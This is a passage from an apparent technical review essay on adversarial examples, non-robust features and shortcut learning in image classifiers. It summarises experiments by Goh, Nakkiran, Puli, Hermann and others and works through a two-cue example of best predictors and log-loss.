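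The alterations may also contain faint versions of features a person would recognise. An attack that pushes an image towards "deer", for example, may add a touch of brown. In the random-target version, the original visible content is unrelated to the label, so even a tiny push of this kind creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leak by training a new linear classifier on only ten features, taken from a simple linear classifier that provably withstands small changes. Trained on the random-target images, the new classifier reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Goh compares this with 88 per cent, but that is the Restricted ImageNet score. The corresponding CIFAR-10 score is 63.3 per cent, so the leak may matter more than the comparison suggests. Goh also notes that more complex features might reveal a larger leak.

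Goh's classifier scored 6.81 per cent with the fixed-target images, which is worse than guessing and is what one would expect if nothing had leaked. The recognisable features in these images start out strongly tied to the wrong class, and a small perturbation can't reverse that. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed-target version partly to rule out such leaks.

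Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that carry no useful features. An ordinary attack moves an image in whatever direction raises the attacked network's confidence in the wrong class, and that direction probably includes some real signs of the class. Nakkiran also chose each step to keep ten other networks, trained separately on the same data, confident in the right class. The attacked network assigned the resulting images to the target class 99.3 per cent of the time, but a freshly trained network did so only 1.7 per cent of the time. For ordinary attacks of the same size, the figures were 99.9 and 82.5 per cent. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with the new images. The network trained on them got 2.8 per cent of ordinary test images right and followed the visible rule on 70.8 per cent.

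So some adversarial examples are faults of one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this in a footnote that cites Nakkiran's examples, and Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them. They claim that useful non-robust features exist and account for part of the vulnerability, so fixing the bugs will not remove all of it. Nakkiran's result also supports them against Wallace. The labels on the bug-only images match the source network's predictions just as well as those on ordinary adversarial examples do, yet a new network trained on the bug-only images learns almost nothing about real photographs, so matching the source's predictions is not enough to explain what a new network learns from ordinary adversarial examples.

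Nakkiran also built a distribution in which every image is nearly all black or nearly all white, with a little random noise in the pixels and one label in ten wrong. A sensible rule would give the same answer after changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel (on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1). Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones. It then changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The vulnerability here comes from memorising wrong labels in the sample. The dataset reading cannot justify it, because a slightly greyer white image is still unlikely to be labelled black in this distribution.

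A further complaint, from Nakkiran, is that the definition is vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on the whole data distribution. Changing the robust feature's values on inputs that never occur is enough to produce one. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a related construction, in which a feature combines a useful, robust part with a useless part that an adversary can change greatly. Such a feature counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its predictive power comes from the robust part.

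This criticism of the formulas is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment. If the alterations had moved only the useless part of such a combined feature, the useful part would still have indicated the old class in the fixed-target images. The new network would then have learned to connect the useful part with the wrong label and failed on ordinary photographs. Engstrom and colleagues make this point and concede that their experiments support a stronger statement than their definitions can express. The accuracy on unaltered photographs is therefore the evidence that matters for the dataset reading, and it would stand even without a satisfactory definition of a non-robust feature.

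The size of the effect depends on the set-up. With ordinary attacks, Nakkiran's fixed-target runs reached 33.2 per cent accuracy on the original test images under one way of limiting the alterations and 23.7 per cent under another. In the second case, the network followed the visible rule more often than it gave the correct label, on 40.4 per cent of the images. So Engstrom and colleagues' claim that networks can prefer non-robust features holds only for some kinds of attack. The evidence that these features exist is much stronger, since even 23.7 per cent is far more than a network following only the visible rule could get.

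### What the faint patterns belong to

A pattern can predict the label without being what Buckner would call an artefact, such as a compression trace or camera effect. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. Such a piece can be highly predictive yet look meaningless on its own, and a small change can erase or imitate it.

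To test this, Springer and colleagues trained networks on mislabelled images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, then tested them on images rebuilt so that only robust features would be useful. If the networks had learned only separate traces unconnected to recognisable content, they should have done no better than chance. On CIFAR-10 the random-target network scored between 21 and 39 per cent, depending on the robustness of the network used to rebuild the images. The fixed-target network scored 31.8 per cent on images rebuilt with an ordinary network, which doesn't really isolate robust features, and between 11 and 14 per cent on the others.

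The fixed-target scores are the better evidence because of Goh's leak, but at 11 to 14 per cent they are only slightly above chance. Springer and colleagues reply that these scores should count as lower bounds, since anything the network learned from visible content would push its score below chance. Their experiment makes it likely that some non-robust features belong to the animals and objects in the pictures. We can't tell from it what share do, and the rest may well be traces of how people made and processed the photographs.

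### Predicting labels and modelling images

All these tests concern labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful for learning about images in other ways. They built a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10, using a method from Ilyas and colleagues other than the mislabelling experiment. The method alters a randomly chosen picture until a network's internal activations resemble those it has for a second picture, then gives the altered picture the second picture's label. The altered picture visibly resembles the second one if the network was trained to resist attacks, but still looks like the original if the network is an ordinary one.

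Li and colleagues used each version for four kinds of training: ordinary classification, *contrastive learning* (matching altered copies of the same picture), *masked image modelling* (filling in hidden patches) and training a *diffusion model* (removing noise). They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal activations and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They divided this by the accuracy for the same kind of training on ordinary photographs, and took the lowest of the four ratios. This was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134.

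They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training and aren't truly useful. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker plants in a dataset. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the mislabelled-image experiment shows that non-robust features are predictive in clean photographs, while a planted mark is not.

The result is also what one would expect even if the features were perfectly real. The distribution of images and labels splits into two factors:

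p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

A classifier trained with log-loss is scored on p(y | x), not on p(x), the probability of the image itself. Filling in patches and removing noise depend on p(x) and involve no labels. In the toy case above, b raises the best predictor's accuracy from 84.1 to 98.7 per cent but accounts for only 0.6 per cent of the inputs' total variance. A network that had to compress each input into one number and then reconstruct it with the least squared error would keep almost nothing of b. That doesn't make b unreal. A hairline fracture covers very few pixels of an X-ray and hardly affects how well the picture can be reconstructed, but it may determine the diagnosis.

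The way Li and colleagues made their images also biases the comparison. The visible picture in a non-robust image is unrelated to its label, and a faint pattern lies on top of it. A network that learns without labels will mostly learn about the visible picture, since nothing in its training favours the faint pattern. A classifier can use the labels to determine which of the two matters. The test therefore shows how prominent a feature is in the image, but an inconspicuous feature can still predict the label on fresh data.

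Label-free training also has faint patterns of its own. Li and colleagues made further non-robust sets from networks trained without labels. The set built from random noise using a contrastive network gave 60.0 per cent accuracy after contrastive training, 18.7 per cent after ordinary classification and 10.1 per cent after masked image modelling. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture when one had trained on labels and the other contrastively. Networks seem to learn the faint patterns that serve their own training objective.

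Li and colleagues have a stronger case on the question of how much of its dataset a classifier has modelled. A CIFAR-10 label carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while the image takes up 24,576 bits before compression. A classifier could match p(y | x) exactly while holding almost no information about which images are likely, what they contain or how their parts go together. On the dataset reading, we should therefore say only that such a network has learned how labels depend on images in its training distribution. Saying that it modelled the dataset implies much more, and there is little reason to believe that of a classifier.

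### Packing features into too few dimensions

Researchers have more recently looked inside the network for part of the explanation. A layer with n units can keep only n features completely separate, with their directions all at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store many more than n by letting their directions overlap a little. This is called *superposition*. Its drawback is interference, where activating one feature slightly activates others whose directions overlap with it.

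In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that attacks exploit this interference. Suppose the direction for "dog" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of fifty unrelated features. Ordinary images activate few of these features at once, so the false signals stay too small to matter. An attacker who nudges all fifty up by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the "dog" signal, although no single nudge is noticeable. The same can happen again in the next layer. The perturbation looks like noise because it is a mixture of many unrelated features.

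Gorton and Lewis's evidence comes mostly from small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units, then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable to attacks, though vulnerability dipped where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training the networks against attacks made them pack in fewer features.

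Nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis relied on indirect signs of it in ResNet18, a standard classifier. They used *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on networks that other researchers had trained to be robust, as one would expect if those networks pack their features less tightly. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last block of layers from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis accept that superposition may be one cause among several.

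The mislabelled-image result is hard to explain by packing alone, an explanation that would make adversarial examples more informative about the network's size than about its data. A network that starts from different random parameters could pack its features differently, and it could then learn little from a combination of nudges that works through the first network's overlaps. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations carry interfering combinations of "genuinely useful circuits". If so, the new network can learn from them because the circuits are useful, and the data would still explain why the pattern predicts the label. Packing would explain why such a slight change has so large an effect.

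Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how many attacks depend on features of the data and how many are what they call *adversarial bugs*. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. They then measured how much each attack changed the copies' average output, and divided that change by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack changed the copies' output about as much as swapping a dog for a ship would. A score near 0 means the attack works only on the network it was made for.

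On CIFAR-10 the mix depended on the size of the attack. Of the successful attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, 64.3 per cent scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6 per cent at 3/255, 14.5 per cent at 5/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. So bugs dominate only among the smallest attacks, most of which fail. Attacks of a more usual size almost always involve features that the copies share. The bugs were also fragile. Random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original answer for 85.7 per cent of a set made by Nakkiran's method, while 95.1 per cent of ordinary attacked images kept their false label.

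Agreement among copies is indirect evidence about the data, because a fault that the architecture produces in every copy would count as a feature. The mislabelling experiment avoids this weakness by testing against the true labels of ordinary photographs. Crawford and colleagues also repeated that experiment and got 62.0 per cent with random targets and 33.4 per cent with fixed ones. With Nakkiran's bug-only images, the scores were 11.3 and 7.8 per cent. These results confirmed the findings of both sides of the 2019 exchange.

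These results also cast doubt on how far editing a network's training data can control its features. Ilyas and colleagues had made their robust version of CIFAR-10 partly to show that ordinary training on the right dataset yields a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues found only limited robustness in ordinary classifiers trained on a robust dataset of this kind, and almost none in networks trained on it by the three label-free methods. In tests by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained on such a dataset classified only 2.0 per cent of images correctly after attacks of size 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained directly against attacks. Most of the successful attacks involved shared features, so non-robust features had apparently come back, perhaps because networks can build robust features out of non-robust pieces. The features a network uses evidently depend on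 how it processes the data as well as on what the data contain.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines the packing and data accounts. Elimadi proposes that training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer to store and less need to pack them. The experiment used the same kind of small network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features (scaled up) and 70 weak ones (scaled down). Training against attacks removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training removed none at two of those levels.

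The design makes this very clean result hard to avoid. The attacks were a tenth as large as the average input. At the levels where ordinary training kept everything, that made them roughly 1 in size, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack could therefore swamp any weak feature, so a network under such attacks benefits little from storing one. These networks also reconstruct their inputs rather than predict labels, whereas Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature by its correlation with a label. Elimadi acknowledges that the match is approximate and that the theory still needs testing on real models. For an image classifier, that would mean finding its internal features, measuring which predict labels and which survive attack, and checking whether adversarial training removes those that predict labels but don't survive.

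## The case that shortcut learners misfit their own training distribution

A cue can carry real information about the label and still be worthless to anyone who has already looked at something better. Suppose the core feature c settles the label completely. Then for every value s of the shortcut

p(y | c, s) = p(y | c)

and the best predictor of the training distribution ignores the shortcut, however strongly it correlates with the label. A network that relies on the shortcut is then wrong about its own data, and nobody needs to bring in another hospital or a cow on a beach to show it.

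CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs used to train networks to tell blond hair from other hair, gives a plausible example. Most of the blond people in it are women, so gender predicts the label. But the hair is in the picture too, and once you have seen that it is blond, the person's gender adds nothing. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use such cases in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* to object that the usual explanations of shortcut learning rest on the assumption that the shortcut improves prediction in the training data. Some researchers make this part of the definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which deals with predicting how well an algorithm will do on a given problem, calls a feature spurious only if it carries information in training that the core feature lacks. If hair settles the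 label, gender in CelebA is not spurious in this sense, yet networks trained on CelebA still use it.

### A dataset with a perfect cue

Puli and colleagues' main test case is small enough to write out. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut s equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise. The classifier receives d numbers:

x = (B·s, y, δ₁, …, δ_{d−2})

The second input equals the label, so the core feature predicts the label perfectly. The δs are noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor B enlarges the shortcut, so the classifier learns it faster, because the weight on a larger input changes more at each training step.

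Puli and colleagues set ρ = 0.9, B = 10 and d = 300, and used log-loss to train a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs, on 1,000 examples. A classifier that copied the second input would always be right. The trained classifier got every training example right, with a loss of about 10⁻⁹. But when they reversed the shortcut, so that it was right only 10 per cent of the time, accuracy was below 40 per cent. It was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

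A reversed shortcut is a distribution shift, so a defender of the dataset reading can dismiss that result. The breakdown by group is harder to dismiss. On fresh examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, the classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time. Where the shortcut disagreed, it was right about 30 per cent of the time. These rates don't depend on how common each group is, so they also tell us how the classifier does on fresh examples from its own training distribution:

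0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

Copying the core feature would score 100 per cent, and copying the shortcut would score 90. So the classifier did worse on its own distribution than the crude rule people say shortcut learners follow. The input also determines the label here, so H(Y | X) is zero and all of the classifier's expected log-loss is misfit.

The same thing happened with a two-layer neural network trained on 3,000 examples with 100 inputs each. It fitted its training sample perfectly and still scored below 40 per cent on the reversed test after 40,000 passes.

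### Memorising the exceptions

In about 100 of the 1,000 training examples, the shortcut points to the wrong label. The classifier labels these correctly by using the noise.

Each example has its own list of 298 noise values. Suppose training multiplies one exception's noise values by its label and adds the result to the weights on the noise inputs. That exception's score then moves towards the right label by the sum of its squared noise values, which is about 298. Any other example's score typically moves up or down by only about 17 (the square root of 298), because its noise values are unrelated to the exception's. Training can therefore move one exception's score a long way while barely changing the others. If training does this for 100 exceptions, the changes to any other example's score typically add up to about 173, still well below 298.

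The noise in a new example matches nothing in the weights, so it shifts the score at random. If these shifts have a standard deviation of 1, we can estimate from the accuracies of 90 and 30 per cent that the shortcut moves the score by about 0.90 and the core feature by about 0.38. The classifier therefore uses the core feature, but less than half as much as the shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues treat overfitting and shortcuts as different kinds of rule. This classifier combines them. It uses a shortcut for most examples and memorised noise for the rest, so the memorisation hides the shortcut's failure on those remaining examples. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) compare this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and added orbits within orbits to explain why some planets seemed to move backwards.

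Bayat and colleagues also tested whether the noise is essential. They used a similar dataset in which the shortcut was again right 90 per cent of the time, with a scaling factor of 5. Without noise inputs, the classifier learned the shortcut first, then shifted its weight to the core feature to fit the exceptions, and eventually classified new exceptions correctly. With noise inputs, it memorised the exceptions instead, which brought the loss to zero and left no training signal to move it towards the core feature. They prove that linear classifiers behave in these two ways when the training set is large and, in the second case, there are enough noise inputs to tell the examples apart. For deep networks, *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small portion of the neurons memorises the minority examples, which gives high accuracy on them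 in training but poor accuracy in testing.

### The preference for large margins

It remains to explain why training takes this route when the core feature alone would have fitted every example. Puli and colleagues blame a preference for large margins. The *margin* of an example is y·f(x), its label times the classifier's score. It is positive when the answer is right, and larger when the score is further from zero. The log-loss, written in terms of the margin, is

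log(1 + e^(−y·f(x)))

The training loss never quite reaches zero, so training continues to increase the weights even after the classifier gets every training example right. Earlier mathematical work had shown that, for linear classifiers, the ratios between the weights approach those of the *max-margin* solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

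A rough calculation shows how using the shortcut can give a smaller sum of squared weights. Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1. The shortcut is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 gives most examples a margin of 1 and adds only 0.01 to the sum. On each of the k exceptions, the shortcut pushes the score 1 the wrong way, so the noise inputs have to contribute 2 the right way. The weights that do this have a sum of squares of about 4k/d. With 10 exceptions and 1,000 noise inputs, the total is 0.05, or somewhat more after allowing for the disturbances to other examples, which is still far below 1.

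In Puli and colleagues' experiment, with 100 exceptions and 298 noise inputs, this crude method would require a squared weight norm of about 1.35, more than using the core feature alone. Combining the core feature, the shortcut and the noise inputs can require a smaller norm than either approach, which is consistent with the estimate above that the classifier used some of each.

Their Theorem 1 makes the argument exact. It says that there are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, for any training set of more than N₀ examples with k exceptions, if

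k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂ √(d/k)

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut more influence than the core feature. It follows that the classifier is right on at most half of fresh exceptions. A corollary shows that this can happen even with fewer inputs than training examples, so an excess of parameters isn't needed. The 1,000-example run doesn't clearly satisfy the conditions, since k log(3n) is already about 800 and d is only 300. It therefore suggests that the effect is wider than the theorem, but it doesn't test the theorem.

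Theorem 2 shows that if there are more training examples than input dimensions, the only classifier that gives every example exactly the same margin puts all its weight on the core feature. Any weight on the shortcut would raise the margins of most examples and lower those of the exceptions. The noise would have to cancel these differences exactly, which it can't do with so many examples.

This suggests changing the loss so that it rises again once a margin gets too large. One version adds a penalty on the square of the score. When Puli and colleagues tried it on the same kind of data, the linear classifier scored 100 per cent on the reversed test within 5,000 passes, while ordinary training was still below chance after 100,000. A penalty on large weights, the usual cure for overfitting, was much less effective. In a run with 800 inputs, a very mild penalty raised accuracy on the reversed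 test to about 50 per cent, but stronger ones made it worse than no penalty, probably because the enlarged shortcut needs so little weight.

The remedy also helped on photographs. For CelebA, Puli and colleagues measured each network's accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender it handled worst. When they chose the networks' settings using gender labels on a validation set, ordinary training reached 72.8 per cent and four versions of the remedy reached between 79.4 and 82.8. When they used only the hair-colour labels, ordinary training fell to 57.5 per cent and the remedy to between 70.3 and 76.7.

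The remedy doesn't change the data, so the shortcut use in the artificial dataset must come from the training procedure. Unlike in the stars and moons case, the sample here contains exceptions that rule out the shortcut, and it had the information needed to do better.

The CelebA photographs support a weaker conclusion, because hair colour may not completely determine their labels. Bayat and colleagues' remedy trains two networks on separate halves of the data and uses each network's mistakes on the other half to find examples that ordinary training would merely memorise. On CelebA it raised accuracy on the worst group from 54.3 to 89.9 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 95.4 to 92.3. If hair colour determined every label and were clear in every photograph, we would expect both to rise. The method gives more weight to rare cases, which may explain some of the fall, but the shortcut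 may also have carried real information about the labels. In that case equal margins are the wrong goal, because the best predictor is more confident about clear photographs than about doubtful ones.

### Predictive cues and available cues

Besides memorising noise, a network can misfit its training distribution by giving cues the wrong weight. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how *predictive* a cue is, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from how *available* it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. The best predictor would weigh cues only by the information they carry about the label, but Hermann and colleagues found that availability also affects how networks weigh them.

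In Hermann and colleagues' artificial datasets, a core feature is right 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut is right at most that often. Each feature has its own scale, and both are spread over the network's 100 inputs. Since neither feature is perfect, the best predictor makes some use of both. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how far the network relies on the shortcut and subtract how far the best predictor does. The result, the *shortcut bias*, lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the network relies on the shortcut more than its training distribution justifies. Testing the dataset reading requires this comparison, which few other experiments make.

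Networks often failed this test. When the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and had 64 times the scale of the core feature, they showed a clear bias towards the shortcut, and deeper networks showed more. In one example that Hermann and colleagues plot, the bias was 0.53. Hermann and colleagues found a similar result with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. ResNet18 relied too much on the circle when it covered more of the picture, even if the square predicted the label better. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than animals do, which may partly explain why networks use them so much.

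Linear classifiers showed little bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The results differ because Hermann and colleagues' inputs contain only the two cues, with no separate noise that a model could use to memorise individual examples. The preference they found comes with nonlinear networks.

Hermann and colleagues also prove a version of this for very wide two-layer networks, using several approximations. A linear network is not biased toward the more available cue. A network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product a·μ, where a is the cue's scale and μ is the distance of its average for each label from zero, in standard deviations. A cue that is right 90 per cent of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has μ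 = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue's scale is about 24 per cent larger. The theorem gives only the direction of this bias, and the effect could be very small. They measure sensitivity by taking repeated derivatives, and the two cues don't differ until the ninth.

A test on photographs used images of waterbirds and landbirds in which the bird matched the label 99 per cent of the time, and varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings fell much further than the best predictor's would have. Making the birds larger or removing the colour from the background reduced the problem. This comparison is less secure than the artificial one because it seems to assume that the best predictor can identify the bird without error. In a real photograph the bird may be small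 or half hidden, and then the best predictor from the pixels would use the background too.

### Cues that are equally good

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on data in which every cue perfectly predicted the label. One training set showed simple objects on a black background, and each class had its own colour, shape, size and orientation. They then tested the networks on images that combined cues from different classes, such as the colour of the first class and the shape of the second.

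Three different kinds of network all relied most on colour. Two relied on it so heavily that their predictions matched each of the other cues only one time in three, the rate expected by chance. In a face dataset where ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. This order barely changed across ten runs with different random initialisations.

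Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference by simplicity. Their network needed at least about 1,200 parameters to learn colour, 4,600 to learn size and 17,600 to learn shape. Even the largest version they tried, with 273,000 parameters, could not learn orientation. Many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. When the researchers started training from a network that already used shape, then moved the starting point further away, the trained networks gradually went back to using colour.

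None of this is misfit because, as with the stars and moons, the cues never disagree in the training images. The experiment does refute the idea that the dataset alone determines how a network behaves, since its behaviour on images where the cues conflict comes from the learner. Hermann and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence against the dataset reading because one cue predicted the label better than the other in their training data.

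### Causes other than the margin

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, question whether margins are the whole explanation. They use the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In extremely wide networks it stays fixed during training, so one can calculate what the network will learn. The calculation splits the output into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue. With a squared-error loss, the error along each pattern shrinks over time t in proportion to

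e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate. The network therefore learns patterns with a large λ first. If the data fall into clusters, such as waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land, the patterns that belong to the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues, and those are usually the clusters where the shortcut works.

The large clusters can keep their advantage after training has finished. Take a linear network, clusters whose centres are all at distance 1 from zero and at right angles to each other, and the same variance σ² within each cluster. The final weight on the direction of a cluster that makes up a share π of the data has size

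π / (σ² + π)

When the variance σ² is 1, a cluster with 45 per cent of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5 per cent gets 0.05. When the variance is 0, both get a weight of 1, so the majority dominates only because the clusters are spread out. Lim and colleagues then show that a very strong penalty on the score, as in Puli and colleagues' remedy, leads to the same decision boundary as training on squared error. Because that boundary still favours the large clusters, Lim and colleagues conclude that the preference for large margins can't be the only cause of shortcut learning.

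This is compatible with Theorem 2. In Puli and colleagues' dataset, the squared error is zero exactly when every margin is 1, and only the core feature achieves that. Lim and colleagues' clusters overlap, so no linear rule is perfect. They note that their formula describes the optimal function for the distribution, which here means the linear function with the lowest squared error. A linear network that is biased towards the shortcut in their setting therefore has the lowest squared error a linear network can achieve, which supports the defender's case more than the critic's.

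*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) distinguishes three things that people often conflate: a shortcut that correlates with the label in training, a classifier that follows it, and failure on new data. The model has only two inputs, a core feature and a shortcut, each +1 or −1. If the core feature always matches the label, a classifier trained with log-loss and a penalty on large weights gives the shortcut some weight, but always less than the core feature. It therefore makes no mistakes on any distribution where the core feature still matches the label, however the shortcut behaves. Its probabilities are still slightly off, because it is more confident when the shortcut agrees with the core feature, while the best predictor would be equally confident either way.

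If the core feature is imperfect, the classifier follows the shortcut as soon as the shortcut is more accurate in training. In one of Li's examples, the core feature is right 77.5 per cent of the time and the shortcut 90 per cent. The best predictor would also follow the shortcut when the two disagree, so the classifier gives the same answers. How well it does on new data depends on how often the shortcut is right there. If the shortcut is still right 85 per cent of the time, the classifier does better than one that follows the core feature, but if that falls to 35 per cent, it does worse than guessing. Using a shortcut and failing after a shift are therefore both poor evidence that a network misfitted its training distribution.

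### Faithful through the architecture and the optimiser

Defenders of the view that shortcut features are faithful can answer these experiments by weakening their claim. They can argue that no learner takes in its data directly, and that a network is faithful to the data as filtered through its architecture and its *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts its parameters. On this view, the network is like a colour-blind witness who can't say whether a car was red or green but isn't giving false evidence about it.

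For the architecture, this idea has a precise form. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from a restricted family V of predictors, such as all linear ones, and defines the lowest expected log-loss that any of them can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f(Y | X)]

If V contains every possible predictor, H_V is the ordinary H(Y | X). We can then call a network faithful through its architecture if its expected loss on fresh data is close to H_V. Lim and colleagues' linear network meets the analogous standard for squared error. Puli and colleagues' classifier fails because its architecture can represent a linear rule that copies the second input and is never wrong, yet the trained classifier got about one in six fresh examples wrong.

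So the defender has to include the optimiser as well, which makes the claim empty. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, on the same architecture and data. Examples with one label formed a single cluster on the left, and examples with the other label formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the labels is bent and depends on both coordinates. Gradient descent produced a straight boundary that used only the horizontal coordinate, while Adam produced a bent boundary closer to the best one.

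Vasudeva and colleagues prove this difference for a simplified version of Adam and a simplified loss, in the limit of unlimited data. They also show that, under some conditions, a bent boundary of this kind makes fewer errors on the training distribution. Memorised noise can't explain the difference, because with unlimited data there is no finite sample to memorise. Yet the defender's account counts both networks as faithful, each relative to its own optimiser, even though they learn different boundaries from the same distribution and one makes more errors. By the same reasoning, a network would count as faithful even if its optimiser never changed its random starting parameters.

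On the evidence so far, optimisers do not seem to distort the data in known and constant ways, which might still have been useful. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that optimisers can select different predictors even when training performance is comparable. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam reduced the harm from shortcuts on several benchmarks, and they attribute this to a weaker preference for simple rules. But Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, warn that Muon, a newer and faster optimiser, may be more prone to fitting spurious features, apparently for the same reason, because it lacks gradient descent's tendency to learn simple solutions first. Results can also vary with the settings of a single optimiser. When Puli and colleagues used Adam on CelebA, accuracy on the worst group varied by more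 than 20 percentage points with the learning rate and the penalty on large weights.

The defender can keep the weaker claim that what a network learns depends on its data in an orderly way. Zech and colleagues' network relied more on the hospital when the hospital predicted pneumonia better, and Hermann and colleagues' networks did the same with the background. But a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high also responds to temperature in an orderly way, and its readings are wrong. A network should count as faithful to its training distribution only if its loss on fresh data from that distribution is close to the lowest its architecture allows. Li's classifier with the imperfect core feature can meet that standard while following a shortcut, but Puli and colleagues' classifier, which has a perfect core feature among its inputs, does not meet it.

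## When the best predictor of the training data would use the shortcut

A fair test of a network's fidelity is whether its loss on fresh data comes close to the lowest possible. The predictor with the lowest loss sometimes uses the shortcut itself, so what a network must do to pass depends on the dataset. Much of the dispute comes from people having different datasets in mind. Defenders of shortcut learners tend to think of datasets like the pooled X-rays, where the hospital adds information about the label that the lungs don't contain, while critics tend to think of datasets where the core feature already determines the label. A dataset with only two cues is enough to show the difference.

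### Two cues

Suppose a network sorts pictures into two equally common classes. Each picture shows a shape, which is the core feature, in some colour, which is the shortcut. The shape and the colour each point to one of the classes. Within a class, whether the shape points to the correct class is independent of whether the colour does.

In the *noisy-shape* dataset, shape indicates the right class 75 per cent of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and colour 90 per cent (9 to 1). The cues agree in 70 per cent of pictures (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). When they agree, the odds multiply to 27 to 1, so the class they indicate has a probability of 27/28, or about 96 per cent. When they disagree, dividing 9 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 1 for the class colour indicates, a probability of 75 per cent.

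The best predictor therefore always names the class that colour points to. It is right 90 per cent of the time, exactly as if it had never looked at shape. Shape affects only its confidence, which accuracy ignores and log-loss doesn't. With logarithms to base 2, so that the unit is the bit, the expected log-loss from colour alone is

0.9 log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) = 0.469

With both cues it is

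0.7 × 0.222 + 0.3 × 0.811 = 0.399

where 0.222 and 0.811 are the expected losses when the cues agree and when they disagree.

If colour is then reversed, so that it is right only 10 per cent of the time, the best predictor of the training data still follows colour and its accuracy falls to 10 per cent. Its log-loss rises to 2.45 bits, worse than the 1 bit from answering "50 per cent" to every picture. Yet its probabilities are exactly those of the training distribution, so here, as in Li's model, failure after a shift is not evidence of a poor fit to the training data. A predictor that used only shape would be right 75 per cent of the time before and after the reversal, but it would predict the training data much less well, with a log-loss of 0.811 bits.

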